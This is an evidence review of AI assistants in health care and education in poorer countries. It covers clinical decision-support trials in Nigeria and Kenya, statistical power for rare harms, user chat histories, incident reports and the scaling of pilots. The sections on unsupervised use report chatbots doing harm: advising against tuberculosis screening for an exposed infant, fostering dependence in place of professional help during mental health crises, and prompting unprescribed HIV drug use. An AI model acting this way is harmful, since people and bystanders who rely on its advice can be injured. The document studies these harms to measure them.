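After reading the advice, health workers changed the medicines for 54 percent of patients, the diagnosis for 41 percent and the tests for 33 percent. In 95 percent of visits they said that the advice had helped them provide better care. They reported an error in only 0.5 percent of visits, perhaps because they had to explain each one in writing. When they left the study, 10 of the 18 who answered the question agreed that the advice had contained errors, though all 19 who were asked wanted to keep using the model.

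The physicians who had treated the patients found an error in 64 percent of the unassisted plans. With the model's help, the figure was 0.9 percentage points lower, with an interval from about 4 points lower to 2 points higher. Errors included minor ones, such as not telling a patient to rest, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

The physicians also recorded the kinds of errors they found. The share of plans lacking a needed medicine fell 2.5 points from 38.3 percent, and the share lacking needed instructions fell 2.2 points from 41.1 percent, both statistically significant changes. Plans were just as likely as before to miss a diagnosis (43 percent) or include an unnecessary medicine (21 percent), and useless tests rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients. Health workers changed the medicines of more than half their patients, so most of the changes in medicines either made no difference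 that mattered to the physicians or cancelled each other out.

The four main outcomes in the analysis plan were any error, a severe error, which plan was better, and whether treatment matched the laboratory results. All four favoured the model, but none of the differences was statistically significant by the usual standard. The result for severe errors came closest to significance. With the model's help, about one fewer plan in every hundred contained a severe error, defined as one at least as harmful as the worst 5 percent in the unassisted plans. If that reduction is real, it would be worth far more than the few cents the model's advice costs, but a difference this small could easily be chance.

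The physicians were apparently not biased against AI. They correctly guessed which plan the model had influenced 58 percent of the time, slightly better than chance. They gave better ratings to the plans they believed it had influenced, so any bias favoured the model. Adjusting for their guesses hardly changed the result. The researchers also had GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, judge the harm. It rated 96 percent of the unassisted plans as capable of causing short-term harm, compared with 52 percent for the physicians, but its ratings also showed no significant improvement with assistance.

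### The same 59 patients, seen and unseen

Three doctors from Bayero University and a teaching hospital in Kano reviewed the records of 59 of the patients. Each had four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine. Two of the three rated each patient's plans without knowing which one the model had influenced. They also saw the treating physician's notes and all the test results, which gave them more information than the Kenyan reviewers in the study by Korom and colleagues, who saw only what the clinician had recorded.

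The table compares their verdicts with those of the treating physicians on the same patients. The intervals are approximate, calculated from the published standard errors.

| | Outside reviewers | Treating physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted plans with an error | 63% | 93% |
| Change in errors with the model's help | −15.8 points (−24 to −7) | −3.6 points (−13 to 6) |
| Change in plans risking short-term harm | −12.5 points | −5.0 points |
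| Change in plans risking long-term harm | −8.4 points | −6.5 points |
| Preference for the assisted plan as less harmful | 25 points in favour | 7 points against |

The researchers chose these patients because the treating physician had rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently. The reviewers' figure of 15.8 points therefore can't be applied to all patients.

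The two groups' estimates of the change in errors are also closer than they look. If their ratings were independent, the interval for the difference between them would run from about zero to 25 points. Counting plans with any error also misses some improvements, since a plan with three errors still counts as wrong after the health worker corrects one. The groups differed more clearly on which plan would do less harm. The outside reviewers mostly chose the assisted plan, while the treating physicians leaned slightly towards the unassisted one.

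Abaluck and colleagues looked through the cases and traced the disagreement mainly to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model tended to prompt health workers to act on it, and the outside reviewers gave much more credit for this than the treating physicians did.

The reviewers may have been right. They had more training, and untreated high blood pressure does its damage over years, which a physician dealing with today's fever may discount. In the World Bank version of their paper, Abaluck and colleagues describe the improvement the reviewers saw as better management of long-term risk. The physicians were also told to judge each plan against their own diagnosis, so a plan that dealt with something they had overlooked would gain little credit. But the model, too, was told that high blood pressure was a low priority unless there were signs of serious heart disease, so the physicians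 may simply have shared the clinics' priorities.

However, the physicians had met the patients. They may have known that a patient had come about something else and was unlikely to take tablets every day for years, which would make the extra treatment worth much less than it seems on paper.

The reviewers may also have been rewarding a fuller note. Someone reading a record can check whether the plan fits it, and a plan that mentions the blood pressure looks more careful than one that doesn't. But the treating physicians read the same two plans, so a fuller note could have impressed them as well. Unlike the reviewers, they had examined the patient, and they also had less training. The study cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

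The physician's judgement is probably more reliable for the illness that brought the patient in. The two groups barely agreed on short-term harm (kappa at most 0.06) and agreed somewhat better on long-term harm (about 0.3). The reviewers' optimism about blood pressure is justified only if patients start treatment and stay on it, which nobody measured.

### What the laboratory tests found

Laboratory tests provide a check independent of either group's opinion. The table shows how many patients with each condition the health workers and physicians decided to test, and how many tests they ordered for people without it. The researchers counted patients with no relevant symptoms as not having the condition. They tested only women and girls aged seven or over for urinary infection, and only adults for anaemia.

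| | Malaria | Urinary infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a known result | 575 | 354 | 449 |
| Patients who had the condition | 15 | 15 | 49 |
| **Of these, tested by:** | | | |
| Health worker alone | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| Health worker with the model | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Physician | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| **Tests for people without the condition:** | | | |
| Health worker alone | 300 | 25 | 37 |
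| Health worker with the model | 278 | 38 | 60 |
| Physician | 129 | 11 | 16 |

The model helped a little with malaria, which health workers tested for far too often. The one malaria case they lost was not really due to the model's advice, which was to make sure the test was positive before starting treatment. The health worker deleted the test from her plan and kept the malaria drug.

For urinary infection and anaemia, the advice led to more tests but found only one more case of each. The added tests found anaemia in about 4 percent of those tested, whereas testing adults at random would have found it in about 11 percent. With so few tests, a result that poor would arise by chance about one time in four, so it doesn't prove that the model's testing advice was bad. The extra tests may still be worth having. At the researchers' price of 50 cents per test, the 15 added urine tests cost about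 $7.50 and found one infection.

The physicians also missed most cases, testing only 4 of the 49 people with anaemia and 9 of the 15 with malaria. They were more economical than the health workers but didn't find more illness. This weakens the physician's plan as a standard of correct care, which affects every comparison that treats agreement with the physician as an improvement.

Without the model's help, treatment conflicted with the test results in 7.4 percent of cases, for example when a patient with anaemia got no iron. The model's help lowered this by 0.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The rate was already low because most health workers wrote plans that gave a drug only if the test was positive.

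### Telling good advice from bad

An unreliable model can still help if the health worker accepts its good suggestions and rejects its bad ones, so the safety case for decision support depends on her judgment. The assistant made an average of 3.8 suggestions per patient. Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 sort them, and it classified 53 percent as bringing the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35 percent as taking it further away, and the rest as unclear.

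Health workers followed 34 percent of the suggestions. The published counts imply the following rates for each kind.

| Kind of suggestion | Followed if it brought the plan closer to the physician's | Followed if it took the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice for the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All | 37% | 34% |

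Overall, health workers were barely more likely to follow good suggestions than bad ones. They had some skill in judging suggestions about medicines and patient advice, but almost none in judging suggested tests, which may help explain why they added so many tests that came back negative. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, members of the British public were about as poor at picking out a model's relevant suggestions.

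For a rough estimate, suppose that each good suggestion a health worker follows brings the plan one step closer to the physician's and each bad one takes it one step further away. The model offered 1.98 good suggestions and 1.32 bad ones per patient, so following all of them would have brought the plan 0.66 steps closer. Health workers followed 0.74 good ones and 0.44 bad ones, which brought it 0.30 steps closer. Following only the good ones would have brought it 1.98 steps closer. On this measure, health workers would have done better to accept every suggestion than to choose as they did, though some bad suggestions could do much more harm than one step implies.

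These figures depend on a model's sorting, on a physician's plan that was often incomplete, and on the method of counting. Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) presented an earlier analysis in slides with the same title as the analysis plan. They started from the differences between the health worker's plan and the physician's, an average of 3.7 per patient. The model's suggestions addressed fewer than 10 percent of these differences, and health workers acted on the suggestion for about 3 percent. Both analyses found that the advice did little to close the gap between the two plans, but they reached different results on how much of the advice was useful.

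Better-trained people also accept wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes an experiment with 46 licensed physicians whose work includes assessing skin conditions. Each made 16 pairs of decisions. The researchers did not say in the invitation that some of the model's answers and cited sources were wrong. The model made the physicians more accurate overall, but they also relied on it when it was wrong. It answered about 86 percent of the eligible questions correctly, so even someone who trusted it too much would usually benefit. The Kano health workers received a much more even mixture of good and bad suggestions, so their judgement mattered more.

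The advice might have been poor because health workers had recorded too little about the patient. To test this, Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the health worker's plan again, this time with the physician's own description of the symptoms and examination. Suggestions about tests that agreed with the physician rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and those that did not fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Suggestions about medicines hardly changed, and the model still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have taken the plan further from the physician's. Better notes would therefore solve only a small part of the problem. The physician's notes may also have been incomplete, and the model could not ask the patient questions.

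Reviewers in the trial by Agweyu and colleagues approved of nearly all the red alerts from AI Consult, but its advice was not necessarily much better than the advice in Kano. The Kenyan reviewers rated only the most serious alerts, and they asked whether the advice was reasonable given the notes. In Kano, a suggestion had to match what one particular physician would do, so a reasonable suggestion could fail.

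### How far the results apply

According to Sautmann and colleagues, the health workers at these clinics were better trained than average, and the patients had more complicated cases than such workers usually treat. The health workers said they would normally have referred 77 percent of the patients to a physician. Whom to refer may be the most important decision a health worker makes. The analysis plan included a test of whether the model improved that decision, but the paper does not report the result.

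The health workers also knew that nobody would carry out their plans and that researchers were watching. They faced no patient demanding an antibiotic and had no reason to sell one. In an ordinary clinic they might prescribe more carelessly, which would give an assistant more to correct, but they might also ignore its advice more often.

The study took place in the dry season, when only 2.6 percent of patients had malaria. Removing malaria tests is a sensible way to save money then, but the same advice could be dangerous a few months later, when malaria causes far more of the fevers. Models newer than GPT-4 would probably make fewer bad suggestions, so health workers would have fewer to filter out, but they would still have to notice the good ones and act on them.

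The ratings came from only six treating physicians and three outside reviewers, so the habits of one or two of them could have influenced the results. No response challenging the study's findings seems to have appeared so far. Sciety, a site that collects reviews of preprints, listed none for the paper by Abaluck and colleagues.

The World Bank version concludes that this kind of support for health workers is "not yet a public health priority" in poorer countries. That conclusion is reasonable for a single round of written advice from GPT-4, given how little the plans improved. It is less well supported for other designs, such as an assistant that prompts the health worker to ask another question before she writes her plan. The blood pressure evidence also suggests there could be a benefit that the treating physicians didn't value and that the study was too short to detect.

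## How much harm the trials could detect

The model's bad advice in Kano reached no patients because physicians provided the treatment, but some of it would reach patients in ordinary use. Whether a trial would detect the resulting harm depends on the type of harm.

| Kind of harm | What a trial needs to detect it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| An average loss | A measure of what people can do without the assistant | Turkish pupils with a plain chatbot did worse in the exam |
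| A loss in one group that the average hides | A split chosen in advance, with enough people on each side | Owners of weaker Kenyan businesses earned less |
| A rare, severe event | Often tens of thousands of people | Too few events in the Kenyan clinics to tell |
| Slow loss of skill | Long use, then a test without the assistant | The Kenyan clinical trial lasted only 12 weeks and had no such test |
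| Harm to people outside the trial | Data on relatives, neighbours or competitors | Apparently unmeasured |

A trial can easily miss harm to a subgroup. Suppose an assistant worsens outcomes by 0.3 SD for a tenth of its users and improves them by 0.05 SD for everyone else. The average effect is slightly positive, so someone who saw only the average would conclude that the assistant was harmless. The estimated difference in effect between two halves of a sample has twice the margin of error of the estimated average effect, so a trial needs four times as many people to detect a difference between the halves as to detect an average effect of the same size.

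Skill loss could take years to appear. Agweyu and colleagues warn that sustained reliance on automated reasoning might erode clinicians' abilities. The fall in red alerts at Penda is mildly encouraging, but testing clinicians' skills would require switching the assistant off.

Even a large, long trial can miss harm to people outside it. A shopkeeper who follows advice to cut prices may take customers from a neighbour who is not in the study. Unnecessary antibiotics promote resistant bacteria, which then infect people who never saw the clinician.

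### How many patients a rare event requires

Of the patients whom Agweyu and colleagues analysed, 17 of 4,654 in the control group died or went to hospital within 14 days, a rate of 0.365 percent. So did 14 of the 4,693 whose clinicians had AI Consult. Suppose an assistant doubled that rate to 0.73 percent. The number of patients needed in each group to detect the change is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

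Here p₁ and p₂ are the event rates without and with the assistant. The figure 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, known as its power. The part in square brackets measures how much the counts vary by chance. With p₁ = 0.00365 and p₂ = 0.0073, the calculation is

7.84 × (0.003637 + 0.007247) ÷ 0.00365² ≈ 6,400 patients per group.

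Researchers multiply the required sample size by a design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, to allow for patients who share a clinician. Here m is the number of patients per clinician, and ρ, the intracluster correlation, measures how alike those patients' outcomes are. Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.006. This design effect raises the required sample size to 9,600 patients per group.

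When each clinician sees many patients, a small change in ρ has a large effect on the required sample size. A British trial of decision support, *Improving Musculoskeletal Care Quality With a Web-Based Clinical Decision Support System*, assumed a ρ of 0.01. In Kenya, that value would raise the design effect to 1.89 and the required sample size to about 12,100. The required sample size could also be lower than 9,600, because rare events may cluster less than common ones.

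| Change to detect | Patients per group | With a design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure halves, from 2% to 1% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| Death or hospitalization triples, from 0.365% | 2,100 | 3,200 |
| Death or hospitalization doubles | 6,400 | 9,600 |
| Death or hospitalization rises by half | 21,400 | 32,100 |
| Death or hospitalization rises by a quarter | 77,000 | 115,500 |
| Death alone doubles, from about 0.062% | 38,000 | 57,000 |

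With about 4,700 patients per group, the trial would probably have detected a tripling of deaths and hospitalizations, but it had only about an even chance of detecting a doubling. Agweyu and colleagues estimate from simulations that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. They and the other parties involved decided not to extend the trial.

After a trial, the confidence interval is more informative than the power. The adjusted odds ratio for death or hospitalization was 0.77, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94. At the control group's rate, that interval corresponds to a range from about 2.6 fewer events per 1,000 patients to 3.4 more. A doubling of the odds therefore looks unlikely, but at the upper limit a service with a million visits a year would have about 3,400 more deaths and hospitalizations annually.

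Missing patients add to the uncertainty. The researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the AI Consult group and 29 in the control group, a difference larger than the total number of serious events in the analysis. Most of these patients probably just didn't answer the phone, but some may have died or been in hospital. If five of the 61 had suffered a serious event and none of the 29 had, the AI Consult group would have had 19 serious events instead of 14, compared with 17 in the control group.

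### When nothing has gone wrong

Reviewers attributed none of the serious events in the Kenyan trial to AI Consult. When no such events occur among n patients, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If each patient has a risk p of a serious event caused by the assistant, the chance of seeing none among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5 percent when np is about 3.

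For the 4,693 patients whose clinicians had AI Consult, the limit is about 1 in 1,560. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, explains that the rule also applies to subgroups. Only 260 of the 4,693 patients were under one year old, so the limit for infants is about 1 in 87. A pilot with 100 users and no serious incidents is compatible with a risk as high as 3 percent.

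These limits are optimistic if incidents went unnoticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no serious adverse events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Agweyu and colleagues were thorough. They made follow-up calls to nearly everyone, and an independent safety board could stop the trial. But the reviewers still had to decide what caused each event, and it is hard to recognize when a model contributed by failing to mention a danger.

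### Why "no safety signal" is weaker than "safe"

Agweyu and colleagues write in their abstract that the assistance "was safe", but in their discussion they warn that the lack of an observed difference does not establish equal safety, and that they had not planned a test of equal safety. The discussion is the better guide, because an ordinary trial assumes that the assistant makes no difference and tests whether the data contradict that assumption. The smaller the trial, the less likely it is to find a contradiction, so a tiny trial will nearly always find no safety signal.

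In a non-inferiority trial, researchers presume that the new treatment is unacceptably worse until the data show otherwise. They first set a margin, which is how much worse a result they could tolerate. They conclude that the treatment is not unacceptably worse only if the whole confidence interval lies on the safe side of the margin. A trial that is too small will usually fail this test. The *Statistical analysis plan* for OMED2, a trial of whether older people with diabetes can take less medication, sets the margin at an average of 0.1 additional diabetes complications per patient.

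In the Kenyan results, the interval for treatment failure ended at one additional failure per 1,000 patients, which would satisfy a non-inferiority margin of, say, five per 1,000. The interval for death or hospitalization ended at 3.4 more per 1,000, which would not satisfy a margin of one per 1,000. If AI Consult made no difference to deaths or hospitalizations, a trial would need about 57,000 patients per group, before any allowance for clustering, to have an 80 percent chance of showing non-inferiority at that margin. Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, because afterward they could choose one that the assistant meets.

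Unsafe advice is much more common than death, so it is easier to monitor. The earlier review at Penda by Agweyu and colleagues found harmful advice in 7.8 percent of visits and hallucinations, or invented content, in 3.4 percent. The hallucinations occurred most often because the model had misread an abbreviation or a drug name. The model's guidance matched local guidelines in 99 percent of visits, so checking only against guidelines would have given a false sense of safety. Most harmful recommendations will not injure anyone, but a clinic can track how often they occur by reviewing a few hundred records.

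### What people ask when nobody is supervising

The trials mostly tested supervised products designed for the task. Guided Learning had locked accounts and a teacher in the room, and AI Consult's output went to a clinician who had examined the patient. Many people instead use a general chatbot at home.

The best evidence on these conversations comes from Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026). They paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their full chat histories, which included 15,555 conversations about health. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored the replies for safety from 1 to 7. A conversation counted as high-risk if any reply scored 3 or less.

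Between 21 and 26 percent of the health conversations were high-risk, depending on the country. The share was 8 to 12 percent for general health information and 33 to 48 percent for questions about symptoms or existing conditions. In each country, more than half of the users who asked about health had at least one high-risk conversation. These users averaged about 21 health conversations, so many would eventually get a bad answer even if bad answers were fairly unusual.

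For 5,657 conversations, the researchers could then give the judging model what the user had revealed in earlier chats, such as an illness or an operation. The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of the conversations that had seemed safe no longer did. Ratings worsened most for fitness advice. Fasting or heavy lifting may be fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with an ulcer or a recent operation. A laboratory test that scores one answer to an anonymous question would miss these risks.

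The high-risk share rose with newer models, from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1, in all four countries, though it fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella mention longer conversations as one possible cause of the rise. Each conversation takes the score of its worst reply, so a longer one has more chances to include a bad reply.

These figures measure risky advice rather than harm, because the researchers did not know what users did next or how their health changed. One author read 128 of the flagged conversations and found a specific fault in each, but knew that the judge had flagged them. No doctor checked the scores. The participants were young, digitally skilled people who do paid tasks online. The study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether users would have got worse advice from a neighbour or a drug seller.

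The study shows harms that a typical trial would not measure. In one conversation, ChatGPT advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for an infant who had been exposed to the disease. A trial that followed only users would not include the infant. In a quarter of the 128 conversations, ChatGPT encouraged unhealthy behaviour or dependence on the chatbot, sometimes in place of professional help during a mental health crisis. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on the same histories, reports that the share of conversations in which people mainly express themselves grew from a few percent to about a fifth or more in every country. Trials that measure only test scores or profits cannot show how this affects people.

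### What incident reports add

Reports of individual incidents can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. *Delhi man self-administers HIV preventive drugs on AI advice, critical* (De Sarkar, 2026) describes a critically ill 45-year-old man whom doctors in Delhi were treating in February 2026 after he took HIV-prevention drugs on an AI chatbot's advice. He had bought a 28-day course without a prescription and, after seven days, developed Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a rare reaction that damages the skin. The reaction can also occur when the drugs are properly prescribed, but the chatbot helped him start them without a doctor, and the seller failed to stop him. In November the Pharmacy Council of India warned against prescribing medicines on the basis of AI suggestions (Farhat, 2026, *Don't Blindly Trust AI for Medicine Prescriptions*).

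One case cannot show how often such harms happen, and collections of cases are little better. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognize AI as a cause, record it and report it. The report must then be picked up by the database and judged relevant. If half of the remaining cases passed each filter, only 1.6 percent would reach the database. The share is probably far lower for harms that develop slowly and for people in remote places.

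Incident databases are especially likely to miss dependence. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, notes that dependence rarely produces a single event to report. The three databases it used also rely mostly on English-language sources. A small number of recorded incidents from Africa or South Asia is therefore no evidence that assistants do little harm there.

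Drug regulators have systems for finding side effects, which can include studies after a drug is approved. For *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, researchers planned to follow 1,250 users of a painkiller after its approval, partly to meet a regulator's requirements. They calculated that if none had liver problems, the true rate would probably be below 2.4 per 1,000. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that there is no comparable system for medical advice from chatbots. Kenya's regulator of medical devices decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eight of the twenty, including Nigeria, Peru and South Africa, had no legal duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI.

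### Do harmful uses reach more people?

In the Center for Global Development's *Cutting Through the Noise*, Han Sheng Chia, who directs the center's AI work, argues that AI could have a bad overall effect even if trials show good results. He contrasts specialized tools such as the Ghanaian mathematics tutor with the general chatbots inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, which together have 3.5 billion daily users. A pupil can photograph her homework and get the answers in seconds, and she is unlikely to move to a better tutor elsewhere because her friends and family are already on these platforms. Chia says there is "overmatch" when harmful uses have much greater reach than beneficial ones, and thinks this may be starting to happen in education.

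His most striking figures come from Central Square Foundation's *Bharat Survey for EdTech 2025* (2026), which covered 12,500 children from low-income households in ten Indian states. Of the children who used technology for learning, 6 percent used a specialized education app and 67 percent used WhatsApp. But teachers and classmates also use WhatsApp to send each other homework, and the survey counted WhatsApp's built-in AI separately. No more than 14 percent of these children used any one AI tool. A fairer comparison is with the 35 percent who used any generative AI for learning, which is still about six times the share who used a specialized app.

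The total harm depends on the harm per user as well as on reach. Suppose, generously, that the specialized apps raised learning by 0.258 SD, as Gemini lessons did in Sierra Leone. With 6 percent of children using them and 35 percent using general AI, a loss of 0.044 SD per general AI user would cancel the gain. The Turkish experiment found a loss about four times as large, but on an exam taken straight after practice. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of a year's unsupervised use in a poorer country. Indian children said they used AI mostly to practise and resolve doubts, but that category includes completing homework, so we cannot tell from the survey how much of this was learning and how much was copying.

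The other evidence is suggestive. Chia cites Colombian teachers who see more polished essays and more failed exams, and a US survey in which nearly 60 percent of teenagers said that pupils at their school often used chatbots to cheat. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning*, the OECD has found results like the Turkish one in studies from Canada, France, Sweden and the Netherlands, all high-income countries. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that 15-year-olds who used AI to summarize, draft or do research had lower science scores than non-users. Weaker pupils may turn to AI more often, so this does not show that AI lowered their scores.

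The PISA survey supports Chia on how many pupils AI reaches. Only 14 percent of pupils said they never or almost never used AI for schoolwork, and the figure was 4 percent in Vietnam, a middle-income country. But fewer than a fifth used it almost daily, and the OECD found some evidence that moderate, critical use could help, as The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) reports. The American students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment also learned more with ordinary AI than without it. General chatbots clearly reach more pupils than specialized tutors do, but it is uncertain whether they do harm on average.

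Chia limits his claim, noting that a farmer who gets good information from a general chatbot may lose nothing by not working out the answer, and that young children often use a parent's phone. The Indian survey supports the second point. Among children with access to a smartphone, 95 percent shared it, and 25 percent of the technology users in grades 1 to 5 used generative AI, compared with 42 percent in grades 9 to 12. Overmatch is therefore most plausible among teenagers.

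One of Chia's proposals is to improve the products people already use instead of expecting them to switch. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all added learning modes that hold back answers, including the Guided Learning mode used in Sierra Leone. A pupil at home can leave such a mode with a tap, so Chia asks whether parents should be able to lock a child's account to it.

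## Why digital pilots rarely scale

Specialized assistants can make up for any harm from general chatbots only if they reach similar numbers of people, and most pilots never reach nearly that many. Some programmes grow but become less effective as they do. Others work well but close when their grant ends, because no government or company takes over. The first problem is one of design and the second of funding, so they need different remedies. Most of the evidence comes from programmes without language models, because few AI assistants have existed long enough to show whether they can scale.

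### How often pilots grow

The best base rate for scaling comes from Development Innovation Ventures (DIV), a fund that USAID, the American aid agency, set up in 2010 to pay for pilots, test them and help the best ones expand. *Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics* (Kremer 2023) lists DIV's first 43 awards, which went to 41 innovations. By May 2020, nine of the 41 had reached more than a million people. The share was 17 percent for pilot awards, each under $100,000, and 25 percent for awards that funded larger tests, but that difference could easily be chance.

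An ordinary pilot probably has a lower chance of scaling. DIV chose its projects with the help of outside reviewers, and they had most of a decade to grow. Most of the awards also paid for things other than software, such as reading glasses, water filters and cooking stoves.

A fund can accept these odds. Duflo and Kremer (2023) valued the benefits of five of the nine successes at $281 million by 2019, about 17 times the cost of the whole portfolio. Kremer co-founded DIV and helped develop some of the innovations, so he is not a neutral judge. But the estimate is conservative in one important way, because it includes no benefits from the other 36 innovations. A health ministry that adopts a single pilot can't spread its risk across a portfolio, so a one-in-five chance is a poor bet unless it has good reason to think its pilot is one of the few that will succeed.

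A base rate for digital health is harder to find. In *eHealth or e-Chaos*, Karamagi, Muneene and colleagues (2022) reviewed ten years of digital health tools in sub-Saharan Africa, 738 in all. They classified 53 percent as established and 42 percent as pilots, with some tools in more than one category. But "established" meant only that a tool had run for at least two years and that its owners planned to continue, so a tool in a single district could qualify. They found no reports of tools that had failed early, and suspect that journals ignore failures or that organisations fear upsetting their funders. The true share of tools that survive could therefore be much lower than 53 percent.

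### Uganda stops new projects

Uganda had so many small mobile health projects that people in the field began citing it as an example of "pilotitis", the habit of starting pilots that never become services. A map in a World Bank blog post shows more than 50 of them. In January 2012 the health ministry halted new digital health projects unless it had approved them, pending proper guidelines, according to Zere, writing for CEHURD, a Ugandan health-rights organisation.

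In *A Ugandan mHealth Moratorium Is a Good Thing*, McCann (2012), then a software developer for UNICEF in Kampala, says the ministry was reacting to a "gold-rush frenzy" in which each aid organisation wanted its own app. One project might track medicine stocks on 50 Samsung phones in one district while another tracked them on BlackBerries elsewhere, with no way to combine the data. The ministry wanted every project to feed a single national database built on the free software DHIS2.

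A central standard can also displace useful local systems. One reader replied to McCann that another East African health ministry had made a remote district replace a system that worked well with a national one that was still full of faults. The reader also worried that approval might come to depend on personal connections, and that small innovative groups would be shut out in favour of large organisations.

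The ministry let only a handful of systems expand during the moratorium. One was mTrac, which health workers use to report diseases and medicine stocks by text message. It reached every district within about a year. But the moratorium did not end pilotitis permanently. ICTworks, a blog on technology in development, has since reported another Ugandan halt to digital health pilots.

### When the effect shrinks

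A pilot usually takes place under better conditions than the service that follows. Researchers pick schools or clinics that have electricity and a willing head. Project staff visit often and fix whatever breaks. The people who run a pilot tend to believe in it, while a government that expands it has to rely on existing staff. Kremer's team allowed for this when it estimated the value of reading glasses for tea pickers. A trial had found the glasses raised productivity by 22 percent, and the team assumed a gain of 11 percent for the millions of glasses that organisations handed out later.

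The AI tutor trials had several of these advantages. The Nigerian pupils had volunteered for extra classes, the Ghanaian schools belonged to the network that built the tutor, and in Sierra Leone a monitor at each school charged the tablets.

#### Contract teachers in Kenya

A trial in Kenya separated the effect of a programme from the effect of who ran it. Earlier trials by charities had found that hiring extra teachers on short contracts raised test scores, and the government planned to hire 18,000 of them. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned schools from across the country to receive a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, one through the education ministry, or none. The sample was 192 government primary schools, according to J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student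 Learning*.

Test scores rose by about 0.18 SD where the charity ran the programme and did not change where the government ran it. Both groups of teachers had the same kind of contract and worked in similar schools, so the difference must have come from how each organisation carried out the programme. The working paper, *Scaling Up What Works*, traces it to practical problems in the ministry and to political forces that the expansion set off.

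Those political forces would not have appeared in a small pilot. The national teachers' union had no reason to fight over a few dozen posts, but it went to court and called a strike over 18,000, demanding permanent jobs for the new teachers. Short contracts were supposed to make teachers work harder, but a teacher who expects a permanent job has less to fear from one. An AI tutor could provoke a similar reaction if a government presented it as a way to hire fewer teachers, and a trial in a dozen schools would not reveal this.

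#### Nudge trials in the United States

Effects can also appear to shrink because the early estimates were too high. The clearest evidence comes from trials in the United States, a high-income country, of "nudges", small changes such as a reworded letter that prompt people to do something. In *RCTs to scale*, DellaVigna and Linos compared nudge trials in academic journals with every trial run by two of the country's largest nudge units, which test such changes for governments. Nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the nudge units' 126 trials, which covered 23 million people.

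DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70 percent of the gap. In an invented example, a new letter truly raises licence renewals by 2 percentage points, and many researchers test it in small trials with a standard error of 2 points. An estimate has to exceed about 3.9 points to be statistically significant, which only about one trial in six would manage, mostly through luck. If journals publish only these trials, the published average will be about 5 points, two and a half times the true effect. If every trial were sixteen times as large, the standard error would fall to half a point, nearly all the trials would be significant, and the published average would be almost exactly right.

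Most of the remaining gap arises because the two sets of trials tested different nudges, so the comparison doesn't show one programme losing five sixths of its effect as it grew. It is still a reason to be cautious about small trials with impressive results. In Sierra Leone, an estimate had to exceed about 0.23 SD to be statistically significant, and the estimate was 0.258 SD. If Gemini lessons truly raised scores by 0.10 SD, the median for education trials in LMICs, any significant estimate from a trial of that size would be more than double the true effect. The true effect may well be as large as reported, but a ministry planning a national programme should expect a smaller one.

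#### Mindspark in Delhi and Rajasthan

Mindspark, an Indian practice programme without a language model, gives each pupil a diagnostic test and then sets exercises at the pupil's level. A trial in Delhi found very large gains. The effect was smaller but still worthwhile when Muralidharan and Singh moved Mindspark into ordinary government schools in the state of Rajasthan (*Adapting for scale*, 2025).

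| | Delhi | Rajasthan |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils with Mindspark | 314 | about 6,500 |
| Who took part | Pupils who had signed up | Whole classes, grades 1 to 8 |
| When | After school, in special centres | In school, instead of some lessons |
| Gain in mathematics after 4 to 5 months | 0.37 SD | 0.15 SD |
| Gain in Hindi after 4 to 5 months | 0.23 SD | 0.11 SD |
| Cost per pupil per year | $180 | $41 in the first year |

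In Rajasthan, researchers randomized 80 schools, half of which received a computer lab. Pupils spent six periods a week in the lab and shared computers when there were not enough. Each lab had a locally hired assistant, paid about $150 a month, who kept the machines running and helped pupils log in but did not teach.

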